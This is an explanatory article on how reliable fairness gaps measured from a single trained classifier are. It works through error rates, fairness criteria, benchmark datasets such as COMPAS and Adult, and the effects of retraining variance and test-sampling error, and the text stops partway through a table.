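# How Reliable Are Fairness Benchmark Results That Rest on One Trained Model?

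## Group error rates, benchmark datasets and the usual one-model experiment

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies automated decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan or whether a defendant goes free before trial. Much of the work concerns binary classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases to predict a yes-or-no label for a new person. A classifier can do well on average and still make far more mistakes on one demographic group than on another. Researchers check for this by training a classifier on a public dataset and comparing its error rates between groups. They test methods for reducing the difference on the same few benchmark datasets. Most of these comparisons rest on one trained classifier or a handful of them, and retraining on slightly different records can change the result.

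### Error rates and error shares

For example, a classifier might predict which of 200 students will pass an exam, with 100 students in each of two groups. Passing is the positive label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, predicted to pass | 48 | 16 |
| Passed, predicted to fail (false negatives) | 12 | 4 |
| Failed, predicted to pass (false positives) | 12 | 12 |
| Failed, predicted to fail | 28 | 68 |

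A group's base rate is the fraction of its members whose recorded label is positive. Here it is 60% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is the fraction of people with a negative label whom the classifier predicts positive. In group A, the classifier predicted that 12 of the 40 students who failed would pass, a rate of 30%. In group B, it made the same error for 12 of 80, or 15%. The false negative rate is the fraction of people with a positive label whom the classifier predicts negative, and it is 20% in both groups (12 of 60 in A and 4 of 20 in B). A gap is one group's rate minus the other's, so its sign shows which group has the higher rate. Group A's false positive rate minus group B's is +15 percentage points.

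Some researchers instead divide the number of errors by the size of the whole group, which gives an error share. The false positive share is 12% in both groups, while the false negative share is 12% in group A and 4% in group B. Switching from rates to shares therefore changes which kind of error differs between the groups, even though the predictions are the same.

The two measures fit together in one line. Write b for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate:

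overall error = (1 − b) × FPR + b × FNR

If group A makes up 40% of the data and has a 30% error rate, and group B makes up 60% and has a 20% error rate, the overall error is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24%. This is a weighted average, so it must lie between the two groups' rates. The error shares are the two terms of the sum, here 12% each, so they add up to the overall error. If the overall error in a published table is larger than both groups' "rates", those columns hold error shares.

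The check catches an important case in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), for which Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained several million classifiers on the standard benchmarks. They define the false positive rate in the usual way, but their results tables contain error shares. For one set of classifiers, the false positive figure of 14.7% and the false negative figure of 18.3% add up to the overall error of 33.0%.

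The best-known dispute in the field shows how much this can matter. It concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores with what defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of 21 points. The corresponding error shares, which divide by everyone in the group, are 21.8% and 14.2%, a gap of under 8 points. The false negative gap also shrinks, from 20 points to about 4, with white defendants on the higher side both times. The gaps shrink because the two groups have different base rates. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, but only 49% of them did not reoffend and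 so could be false positives, against 61% of white defendants.

### Three fairness criteria

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the criteria that most experiments still use. Let Y be the recorded label, Ŷ the prediction and G the group.

Equalized odds asks for equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates (a true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate):

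Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity keeps only the half that concerns people with the favourable label, such as borrowers who would repay:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = 1)

Demographic parity leaves the label out and compares how often each group gets a positive prediction:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The exam classifier meets equal opportunity, since it recognises 80% of the passing students in each group. It fails equalized odds because the groups' false positive rates differ by 15 points. It also fails demographic parity by 32 points, because it predicts a pass for 60% of group A and 28% of group B. A perfect classifier would have a larger gap of 40 points, the difference in base rates. Hardt and his co-authors object that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier where base rates differ.

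Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so an evaluator needs to fix a tolerance in advance to claim parity. Hardt and colleagues also simplified the problem by assuming that they knew the joint distribution of group, label and prediction, which set aside the error that comes from a finite sample. Their criteria therefore describe one fixed classifier applied to a whole population, whereas an experimenter has a limited number of test subjects and a classifier that would have come out somewhat differently if it had been trained again.

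### The benchmark datasets

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021. They found more than 200 datasets, over 100 of which appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Researchers have since also used newer and much larger census and mortgage datasets.

| Benchmark | What the classifier predicts | Groups commonly compared | People or records |
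|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | New arrest within two years | Race, sex | 6,167 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race | 48,842 before cleaning |
| South German Credit | Whether a borrower kept to the contract | Sex | 1,000 |
| Folktables | Five census tasks | Sex, race, age | 620,937 to 3,236,107 |
| HMDA mortgages | Whether the lender approved the loan | Sex, race, ethnicity | 244,107 (New York, 2017); 576,978 (Texas, 2017) |

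As a benchmark, COMPAS refers more to ProPublica's records than to the commercial tool. Researchers train their own classifiers on the defendants' histories. The label is a new arrest, which depends on policing as well as behaviour. The labels also contain a processing error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this mistake raises the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. It can distort error shares more, because they depend directly on the base rate.

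**Adult.** These records come from a 1994 US census survey. The version in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, covers 48,842 people (*Adult*, 1996), but some experiments use fewer. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a cleaned version with 45,222, and Cooper and colleagues used one with 30,162. A more serious problem is the $50,000 income threshold that determines the labels. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues calculated that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among black people and the 89th among women. Nearly everyone in those two groups therefore has a negative label, and a classifier scores well on them by predicting low incomes. A standard model was right for 85% of all people and for 92.7% of women. When Ding and her colleagues moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, the fairness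 gaps changed substantially.

**South German Credit.** This corrected edition of German Credit contains 700 good and 300 bad loans made by one bank between 1973 and 1975. Researchers have often used it to compare men and women, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) carries a warning that the borrowers' sex can't be recovered, because one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. Cooper and colleagues dropped everyone with that code, which left 690 people. Apart from widows, whose code is unclear, the remaining women are single and the remaining men are or have been married, so any gap by sex is also a gap by marital status.

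Ding and colleagues built **Folktables** to replace the Adult dataset, using data from the American Community Survey, a mandatory yearly census survey. The five tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of five years in every state and Puerto Rico. Even with this much data, a logistic regression (a simple standard classifier) reached only 73.7% accuracy on the address task, against 73.6% for giving everyone the same answer.

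**HMDA** is short for the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, the US law behind the data. Cooper and colleagues cleaned the records for 2007 to 2017, which cover more than 140 million loans, and released software for using them. The label is the lender's own decision, so a classifier that copied a biased lender perfectly would show no difference in error rates between groups. A "false positive" is an application that the classifier would approve but the lender refused or closed as incomplete.

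All of these group comparisons depend on choices about who counts as a group. Cooper and colleagues reduced race to white and non-white throughout. Such simplification is common. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers widely drop small minorities or merge them into one "other" group. Simson and colleagues could identify, or at least guess, the protected attribute in only 233 of the experiments.

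### The usual experiment

With a dataset chosen, the standard procedure has five steps.

1. Split the records at random into a training part and a test part. The test part is often 20% to 30% of the whole.
2. Train one classifier on the training part, or a few by cross-validation, which means cutting the data into several pieces and training once for each piece, with that piece left out.
3. Compute each group's error rates and report the absolute gap, that is, its size without its sign.
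4. Apply a mitigation method, a change meant to shrink the gap.
5. Measure again, and report a smaller gap along with any loss of accuracy.

A researcher can mitigate unfairness by altering the data before training, adding a fairness constraint to the training, or adjusting the finished classifier's outputs. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method of the last kind. It picks a separate cut-off score for each group, with some random decisions where necessary, so that the groups' error rates match. Ding and colleagues compared one method of each kind on Adult and found that how well each worked depended on the income threshold.

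Researchers still use this procedure. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) tested a fairness method for large pretrained models that make predictions on a new table of data without further training. The team built 120 tasks from Folktables (five prediction problems, three protected attributes, eight states) and measured gaps under all three criteria above. Compared with the strongest comparable model, their method improved the fairness measures by 32% to 75% and lowered accuracy by 2% to 11%. This is a careful version of the experiment, and an average over 120 tasks is steadier than a result on COMPAS alone. But the tasks overlap, since each state's data for a prediction problem is used three times, once per protected attribute. The standard deviations also come from only three random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices),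 which is very few for estimating a spread.

Dropping the sign in step 3 also hides which group a classifier disfavours. Two classifiers with gaps of +5 and −5 points get the same score, and Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on COMPAS do differ in which group they disfavour.

### From one model to a distribution

A trained classifier, or model, depends partly on chance. One source of chance is which people happened to be in the training data. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists others for neural networks: the random split of the data into training and test parts, the random numbers from which training starts, and the random order in which the program goes through the examples. Each of these can change the model, though none is related to the question under study.

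The learning process consists of the draw of training data, the training procedure and the procedure's random choices. One execution of this process, or run, produces one model. The distribution over models, which Cooper and colleagues write as μ, is the set of all models the process could produce, each with its probability. Their definition is narrower because they vary only the training data, drawn afresh from the same population, and hold the other choices fixed to isolate the effect of the data.

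If h is a model drawn from μ, then its false positive rate in each group depends on h, and so does the gap:

gap(h) = FPR of h in group a − FPR of h in group b

The gap is therefore a random quantity, and its distribution over all the models has an average, a spread, and some fraction of models on either side of zero. The usual experiment produces only one, three or five values of gap(h), each measured on a limited number of test subjects. Suppose a single run on COMPAS gives a gap of eight points against non-white defendants. How close is that to the average gap, and how many other models from the same process would have a gap in the opposite direction?

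## Deciding what the fairness claim is about

A researcher who finds an eight-point gap in one run on COMPAS may need to check it against other runs, depending on what they want to conclude from it. "This classifier is unfair" can be a claim about four different things, and each requires a different measurement.

| What the claim is about | Example | What the evaluator has to measure |
|---|---|---|
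| One fixed model | "The model our bank uses rejects creditworthy women at a higher rate than creditworthy men." | The gap of that model |
| A learning process | "Random forests trained on 4,000 COMPAS records tend to disfavour non-white defendants." | Gaps over many runs of that process |
| A dataset | "Classifiers trained on Adult disfavour women." | Gaps over several learning processes, or a property of the data itself |
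| A mitigation method | "Separate cut-off scores shrink the gap." | The change in the gap between runs with and without the method |

Zhang and Chu (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different People* that even a fixed model includes the arithmetic used to run it, because rounding can push a person's score across the cut-off. Changing the arithmetic alone altered no verdicts in their main tests. But when they ran a large language model in a compressed 8-bit format, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and it passed a fairness audit that it had failed at higher precision. A claim about a deployed model should therefore specify which version is used on people.

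A learning process can produce models with different fairness gaps, so anyone making a claim about the process has to choose how to summarize those gaps.

### Five quantities

Suppose that five runs of one process give false positive gaps of +8, +5, +1, −4 and −6 percentage points, where a plus sign means that group A has the higher rate. For simplicity, treat these five models as the whole distribution, each equally likely. Then:

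mean signed gap = E[gap(h)] = (8 + 5 + 1 − 4 − 6) / 5 = 0.8

mean absolute gap = E[|gap(h)|] = (8 + 5 + 1 + 4 + 6) / 5 = 4.8

probability of exceeding a 5-point tolerance = Pr(|gap(h)| > 5) = 2/5

The model at exactly +5 stays within the tolerance, so only the models at +8 and −6 exceed it.

| Quantity | Value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of one model | +8, +5, +1, −4 or −6 | How unequally this model treats the two groups |
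| Mean signed gap | +0.8 | On average, the process barely favours either group |
| Mean absolute gap | 4.8 | A model from this process typically has a gap of about 5 points, in one direction or the other |
| Probability of exceeding the tolerance | 40% | How likely a single run is to produce an unacceptable model |
| Gap of an ensemble | Unknown from these figures | How unequally a system that combines the models treats the groups |

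Opposite gaps cancel in the **mean signed gap**. They also cancel in practice in one kind of system, which draws a classifier at random for each person, much as courts assign cases to judges. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied such systems in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. In one of their examples, one classifier accepts every woman and no men, and another does the reverse. Tossing a coin between them for each applicant gives everyone a 50% chance of acceptance, and the mean signed gap is zero, although each classifier alone has a gap of 100 points. Likewise, a court that drew one of the five models afresh for each defendant would have an expected gap of 0.8 points. If it drew one model and kept it, the gap would be one of the five original values.

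Cooper and colleagues' definition of error rates for a whole learning process matches this random system. Their process-level false positive rate is the chance that a randomly drawn model gives a positive prediction to a randomly drawn group member with a negative label. The difference between two groups' process-level rates is the mean signed gap.

The **mean absolute gap** is never smaller than the size of the mean signed gap, and equals it only when no two models have gaps in opposite directions. The difference between 0.8 and 4.8 therefore shows that some models disfavour one group and some disfavour the other. Small test sets also tend to inflate measured absolute gaps.

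**Probability of exceeding a tolerance.** Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed building learning algorithms around this quantity. They write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For a fairness gap, g could be the absolute gap minus the tolerance. Chance enters only through the training data, so the requirement applies to algorithms, not individual models. In one test, the team predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students and kept the difference in average prediction error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. The algorithm can also return no model if the data provide too little confidence.

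A mitigation method that lacks such a guarantee can hit its target on average and still miss it in many runs. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) trained constrained models on bootstrap samples of COMPAS. Using race, sex and age improves a model's fit, and they measured unfairness by how much of that improvement a model kept. They set a limit on this amount. The models' unfairness centred close to the limit, but some models exceeded it. They treat this spread as the risk of deploying an unfair model, and suggest penalising a model that is too unfair much more heavily than one that is fairer than required.

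The fairness gap of a majority-vote ensemble can't be calculated from its members' gaps alone. For example, three models could each classify 30 people with negative labels in group A and 30 in group B. In group A, each model wrongly predicts positive for a different ten people. In group B, all three wrongly predict positive for the same ten. Every model then has a false positive rate of one third in both groups, so its gap is zero. The majority vote removes all the errors in group A, because each person there gets only one wrong vote. It removes none of the errors in group B. The ensemble's false positive rate is therefore zero in group A and one third in group B, a gap of 33 percentage points against group B.

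The effect is milder with real data. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, combined ten neural networks by averaging their outputs. When the networks predicted age group from photographs of faces, the ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than its average member. But the difference between men and women in positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points, and the difference in true positive rates grew by 1.7. On some other tasks the ensemble had smaller gaps than its members. The team gives the same explanation as in the example above, that the networks disagreed more about some groups than others and averaging helps most where members disagree. A claim about an ensemble therefore requires building and testing the ensemble itself.

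### The case for judging the deployed model

A court or a bank normally uses one model for everyone. Suppose the five models predict reoffending, and a court adopts the one with a gap of +8. For every 1,000 people in each group who would not reoffend, that model wrongly flags 80 more in group A than in group B. The −6 model would have disfavoured group B, but nobody used it, so it does not offset the harm to the people wrongly flagged in group A.

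An average may not describe any model that someone could deploy. None of the five models has the average gap of 0.8 points. Cooper and colleagues give the same warning about their own averages. Their random forests trained on the New York mortgage data had a mean false negative share of 10.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% for other applicants, but possibly no individual model has that difference of 0.7 points.

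US discrimination law also concerns what a firm actually adopted. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a firm may be liable if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its business equally well. Retraining can supply such alternatives, because models of similar accuracy can have quite different disparities. The other models in the distribution can therefore count against the firm. If the +1 model is as accurate as the +8 model, the firm could have avoided most of the gap by deploying the +1 model. (The usual legal measure is the difference in selection rates, but the reasoning is the same.) How hard a firm has to search is unsettled, and Hays and colleagues found no consistent answer in case law or regulators' guidance.

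### The case for judging the distribution

A researcher who publishes a result on COMPAS usually has no plan to deploy the model. Readers want to know what will happen when they train their own classifiers on similar data, or when they apply the proposed method elsewhere. If the fairness gap changes direction when the model is retrained, they can learn little about either from the published figure.

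Statisticians make the same distinction for ordinary prediction error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, separate the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error over all training sets of the same size. They write that someone deploying a specific model cares most about that model's error, while a researcher comparing algorithms may want the average. Cross-validation is better at estimating the average. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that the cross-validated error carries no information about the fitted model's error once the input features are known. Their proof doesn't cover fairness gaps, but it is a good reason not to present a cross-validated gap as a measurement of the final model. Testing that model on people outside its training data avoids the problem.

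A confidence interval from one run usually covers the uncertainty from testing on a finite number of people but leaves out the variation between runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech model differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread across the six was 2.7 times as wide as the interval a single run would have given.

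This variation is a particular problem for claims about mitigation methods. Suppose a researcher's first run gives the +8 model, and the method does nothing except train again. The other four models all have smaller absolute gaps, so getting any of them on the second run would make the useless method appear to work. Cooper and colleagues argue on similar grounds that researchers should recheck earlier papers that reported unfairness on a benchmark and then showed a method reducing it.

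Both sides can be right about the same five models. The deployed model can disfavour group A by eight points even if the learning process produces models that, on average, barely favour either group. The claims conflict only when someone presents a result about the deployed model as a result about the learning process, or the reverse. A researcher makes this mistake by training one model and declaring the dataset unfair, or by finding a small average gap and declaring the individual classifiers fair. Cooper and colleagues come close to the second version when they write that, after accounting for arbitrariness, "most measurements of unfairness vanish". Their evidence concerns averages and ensembles, and they also report that individual models had radically different error rates between groups.

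A result about the distribution can justify a claim about single models if nearly all of the models lie within the tolerance. The mean signed gap can't establish that, since large opposite gaps can cancel out. The mean absolute gap gives a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the share of models above a tolerance t is at most the mean absolute gap divided by t. In the example, this bound is 4.8 / 5, or 96%, which is nearly useless when the true share is 40%. An evaluator who wants to make this claim should estimate the probability of exceeding the tolerance directly, which takes far more than five runs. If two of five sampled models exceed the tolerance, an exact 95% confidence interval for the probability is about 5% to 85%.

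### Fairness of the data and fairness of a model

A claim about a dataset can also leave trained models out altogether. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, distinguish "model fairness", which concerns one fitted model, from "data fairness", which concerns the process that generated the data. Let X be a person's features, G the group and Y the recorded label. Write D(x) for the true probability of a positive label among people with features x. One of their measures, a version of demographic parity, compares the average of this probability between groups:

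data gap = E[D(X) | G = 1] − E[D(X) | G = 0]

They give the example of a university that wants to know whether decisions based on its application materials would disadvantage some group. The university has no particular algorithm in mind, so there is no model to audit.

The data gap also differs from the mean gap over models, which depends on the algorithm and the number of training records, whereas the data gap would be the same whatever anyone trained. Comparing the data gap with a model's gap can help an institution decide what to fix. A bigger or more representative sample may help if the model's gap is large and the data gap is not, but more records of the same kind probably won't remove a large data gap. Rudoler and colleagues say that data fairness complements model fairness and doesn't replace it, and that nobody should deploy an unfair model just because its data were fair. Their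 measure also takes the recorded labels as given, so it would miss any bias in how police make the arrests that COMPAS records.

Nobody knows D(x), so Rudoler and colleagues estimate it with machine learning and then use the labels of held-out people to correct the estimate. They tested this on simulated data, including a case in which the true data gap was zero. For each combination of training and test size, they drew 1,000 training sets. The standard confidence interval was about right for each fitted model's gap, but it often missed the data gap. Larger test sets could make this worse, because the interval narrowed around the gap of one model. The corrected intervals did better at every size the researchers tried.

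On Adult, the two approaches produced similar demographic parity gaps between men and women, with a data gap of 18.0 points and a model gap of 17.8. The gaps differed more for equal opportunity, which compares only people with incomes above $50,000. The data gap was 7.2 points (95% interval 3.9 to 10.5) and the model gap was 10.1 (7.4 to 12.9).

These figures compare average probabilities, while most fairness benchmarks compare yes-or-no predictions. When Rudoler and colleagues applied a cut-off to the probabilities, their estimates for the data and for the model became identical, at 12.2 points for equal opportunity (8.2 to 16.2). The estimates match because the method for yes-or-no predictions assumes that errors in the fitted model move very few people across the cut-off. Rudoler and colleagues did not verify this assumption for Adult. Retraining changes a measured gap by moving people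 across the cut-off, so a researcher running the usual benchmark experiment still has to train more models to find out how much the gap depends on the run.

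## How a single model's gap can mislead

The gap from one run can differ from the learning process's mean gap because the run produced an unusual model or because the test set contains an unusual sample of people. An evaluator with only one number can't tell these two causes apart, or distinguish either from a disparity that every model would show.

### Three parts of a measured gap

Write m for the process's mean signed gap, gap(h) for the gap of model h in the whole population, and ĝ for the gap that the evaluator measures on a test set. Then:

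ĝ = m + [gap(h) − m] + [ĝ − gap(h)]

The first bracket is the **model effect**, the difference between this model's gap and the process's mean gap. It comes from the training data and from random choices during training, and it would remain even if the evaluator tested the model on everyone. The second bracket is the **test-sampling error**. It arises because the test set is finite, and it shrinks as more people are tested.

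If the test subjects are independent of the training data, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The test-sampling variance depends on the number of people behind each rate. For a false positive rate p in a group with n true negatives, it is p(1 − p)/n, so for the gap between groups a and b:

s² = p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b

Suppose a test set contains 200 true negatives from one group and 600 from the other, and the model's false positive rate is 20% in both. Then s² = 0.16/200 + 0.16/600, so s is about 3.3 percentage points. The smaller group contributes three quarters of the variance. If the models' population gaps also vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation is √(3.3² + 3²), or about 4.4 points.

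Even with a large dataset, one group's error rate may be based on few people. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, tested a random forest on about 6,500 people, a fifth of their 32,561 Adult records. The false negative rate was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, with 95% margins of error of 2.6 and 6.4 points. Combining the margins gives a gap of 6.0 ± 6.9 points, so the data can't rule out a gap of zero. The women's margin is wide because their false negative rate is calculated only from women with high incomes, and the test set had only about 200 of them.

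Accuracy is steadier than a fairness gap because it uses the whole test set. In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty measured the difference by resampling the test set while keeping the models fixed. They trained logistic regressions on 5,000 COMPAS records, then drew 800 bootstrap test sets from the other 1,150. For a model without race as an input, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points for accuracy and about 4.5 points for the absolute gap in true positive rates between black and white defendants. On South German Credit, with 400 people held out and groups defined by age, the standard deviations were about 2.1 and 5.9 points.

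When the training and test sets are both small, the two sources of error combine. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes classifiers that predict people's occupations. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000 observations, most classifiers recognised surgeons of one sex less often, but some had a gap in the opposite direction. With 10,000 observations, the test set had only 41 predicted surgeons. Since each sample changed both the model and the test subjects, the reversals can't be attributed to retraining alone.

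### Why absolute gaps overstate small disparities

The average absolute gap over many experiments comes out too high when the true gap is small, because taking absolute values keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out.

To find the size of this overstatement, suppose the measured gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. The distribution is symmetric, so its expected absolute value is twice the integral over the positive half:

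E|ĝ| = 2 ∫₀^∞ x · (1 / (s√(2π))) · exp(−x²/(2s²)) dx = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

In the example above, test-sampling error alone gives an expected absolute gap of 2.6 points, even though the model treats the groups equally. Adding the model effect raises this to 3.5 points, and about one run in four would then have an absolute gap above 5 points.

If the mean gap m isn't zero, the formula becomes

E|ĝ| = s√(2/π) · exp(−m²/(2s²)) + m[1 − 2Φ(−m/s)]

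where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table keeps s fixed for simplicity, although in practice it changes a little with the error rates.

| Process's mean gap | Expected absolute gap, test-sampling error only (s = 3.3) | Expected absolute gap, with the model effect (s = 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

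The overstatement nearly disappears when the real gap is 10 points, because the measured gap almost never crosses zero. A single run can still be far off, and about one in eight would show a gap under 5 points, but a run is about as likely to understate the gap as to overstate it. On average, then, single-model studies exaggerate unfairness mainly when the real disparity is small compared with the noise.

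Averaging absolute gaps over many runs doesn't solve the problem. If the mean gap is zero and each run uses a fresh test set, the average would approach 3.5 points. That overestimates even the process's mean absolute gap, which is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points. The other 1.1 points come from testing on too few people.

Taking the absolute value of the gap can also make a mitigation method look as if it stabilises the gap. After Kamp and colleagues adjusted the COMPAS model's outputs for equal opportunity, the average absolute gap fell from 21.7 points to 3.5, and its standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.5. If the signed gap had averaged zero after the adjustment but varied as much as before, the average absolute gap would have been about 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The method therefore seems to have removed the gap on average, but the smaller spread may come entirely from taking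 absolute values.

### Correcting an inflated measure

Measures for more than two groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rates, have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them and found that test-sampling error inflates them all, through proofs for some and simulations for the rest. For one measure, the variance of the rates across groups, they worked out the exact overstatement. It equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so an evaluator can subtract it:

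corrected variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

With two groups, this reduces to a simple rule for the gap:

corrected squared gap = ĝ² − s²

Suppose the evaluator measures a gap of 5 points and s is 3.3. The corrected square is 25 − 10.7 = 14.3, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.8 points. If the corrected square is negative, as it would be for a measured gap of 3 points, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. The corrected square is right on average, but setting negative values to zero or taking the square root brings back some error.

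This estimates the gap of the one model the evaluator tested. To estimate the process's mean gap, the evaluator also has to subtract the variance of the model effect, which takes several runs to estimate. In the example, that leaves 25 − 19.7 = 5.3, and the square root gives a gap of about 2.3 points.

Bootstrap intervals need a further correction. A bootstrap test set is a random sample from a test set that was already a random sample, so its rates contain two rounds of noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the usual sampling variance from each bootstrap result. They tested this "double correction" on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people and equal true performance in every group. The true value of zero fell within 99.7% of the double-corrected 95% intervals, but within none of the standard or single-corrected ones.

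The correction also changed a result on the Adult dataset. Lum and colleagues compared the true positive rates of a boosted-tree classifier across five racial groups and across eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity for both race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. Very small groups provide little evidence either way, so this doesn't establish parity.

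*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) offers another way to handle a small test set. It treats the measured gap as an average of contributions from individual people, then uses Bernstein's inequality to bound how far that average is likely to be from the population gap. Like the published correction by Lum and colleagues, the bound applies to one fixed model and leaves out the model effect.

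### Averaging many models on one test set

Suppose a researcher trains 100 models, tests them all on the same people and averages the signed gaps. The model effect shrinks from 3 points to 0.3, because independent deviations partly cancel. But if the models all make mistakes on the same people, the test-sampling error stays at 3.3 points however many models the researcher trains. A 95% interval based only on the spread between runs would be about ±0.6 points, while the uncertainty about the population is about ±6.4.

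The remaining error is somewhat smaller if the models disagree about individuals. Suppose 30% of the true negatives in each group are hard cases, two thirds of the models wrongly flag each hard case, and no model flags any other true negative. The false positive rate is still 20%, but averaging over the models now leaves a test-sampling error of about 2.5 points, because the share of hard cases in each group of the test set varies by chance.

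Such disagreement also makes the runs look more different than they are. Two models with the same false positive rate in the population can flag different people, and so have different rates on a finite test set. In this example, a true model effect of 3 points would appear as a spread of about 3.7 points.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that most of the variation in accuracy between runs can come from the particular test images used, not from real differences between the models. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and changed only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on the whole population of such images was only 0.033 points. Jordan also split the test images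 into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images in the first half.

The estimate works by subtracting the variation that would arise if each test case were a separate coin toss. Let eᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify case i. Then:

model variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance between runs on the test set − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

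An evaluator can adapt this to a false positive gap by computing the sum separately for each group's true negatives and subtracting both sums from the gap's variance between runs. With hundreds of people in each group, the factor n/(n − 1) hardly matters.

Jordan measured overall accuracy, though, and kept the training data fixed. Models with equal accuracy can still distribute their errors differently between groups, and redrawing a few thousand COMPAS records may change a model much more than a new seed does. Jordan also found two exceptions. The estimated population accuracy of BERT-Large, a large language model, varied by 2.08 points between fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also varied more when tested on sketches.

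*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* studied speech models under a similar shift, training them on one collection of recordings and testing them on others. It compared accents by dividing the highest group's word error rate by the lowest group's. Enlarging the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 raised the smallest group from 51 to 1,500. The usual confidence interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation of the ratio between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. The seeds had therefore produced models that really differed.

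Much of that difference, however, arose because some seeds gave models that were worse for everyone on the new recordings, regardless of accent. After the team adjusted for overall error, only 4% of the variance in the accent ratio remained, compared with 81% for their main measure of ethnic differences. An evaluator who finds a large model effect should therefore check whether it is specific to a group or reflects a few generally poor models.

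### When disagreement between models adds real errors

Variance between models can create a gap as well as make its measurement less precise. Suppose a negative prediction would be best for every true negative, but each model wrongly flags a random 25% of them in group A and 10% in group B, with different people each time. In a large population, every model has a gap in false positive rates of almost exactly 15 points. There is practically no model effect, and averaging the signed gaps over 100 models still gives 15. Yet the whole gap comes from variance in individual predictions, and a majority vote over many models would flag almost none of these people.

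Chen and colleagues separate such errors from others by splitting the mean gap into noise, bias and variance. They start with one person's features and define the optimal prediction as the label that is most likely given those features. They imagine training the same algorithm on many random training sets and take the majority vote of the resulting models. Then:

- **Noise (N)** is the probability that the person's label differs from the optimal prediction.
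- **Bias (B)** is 1 if the majority vote differs from the optimal prediction, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Variance (V)** is the fraction of models that disagree with the majority vote.

The person's expected error, averaged over models and labels, is

expected error = cₙN + B + cᵥV

Here cᵥ is +1 if the majority vote is optimal and −1 if it isn't. The factor cₙ is twice the fraction of models that make the optimal prediction, minus 1. For example, if two people each have a 10% chance of a positive label, "negative" is the optimal prediction for both.

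| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
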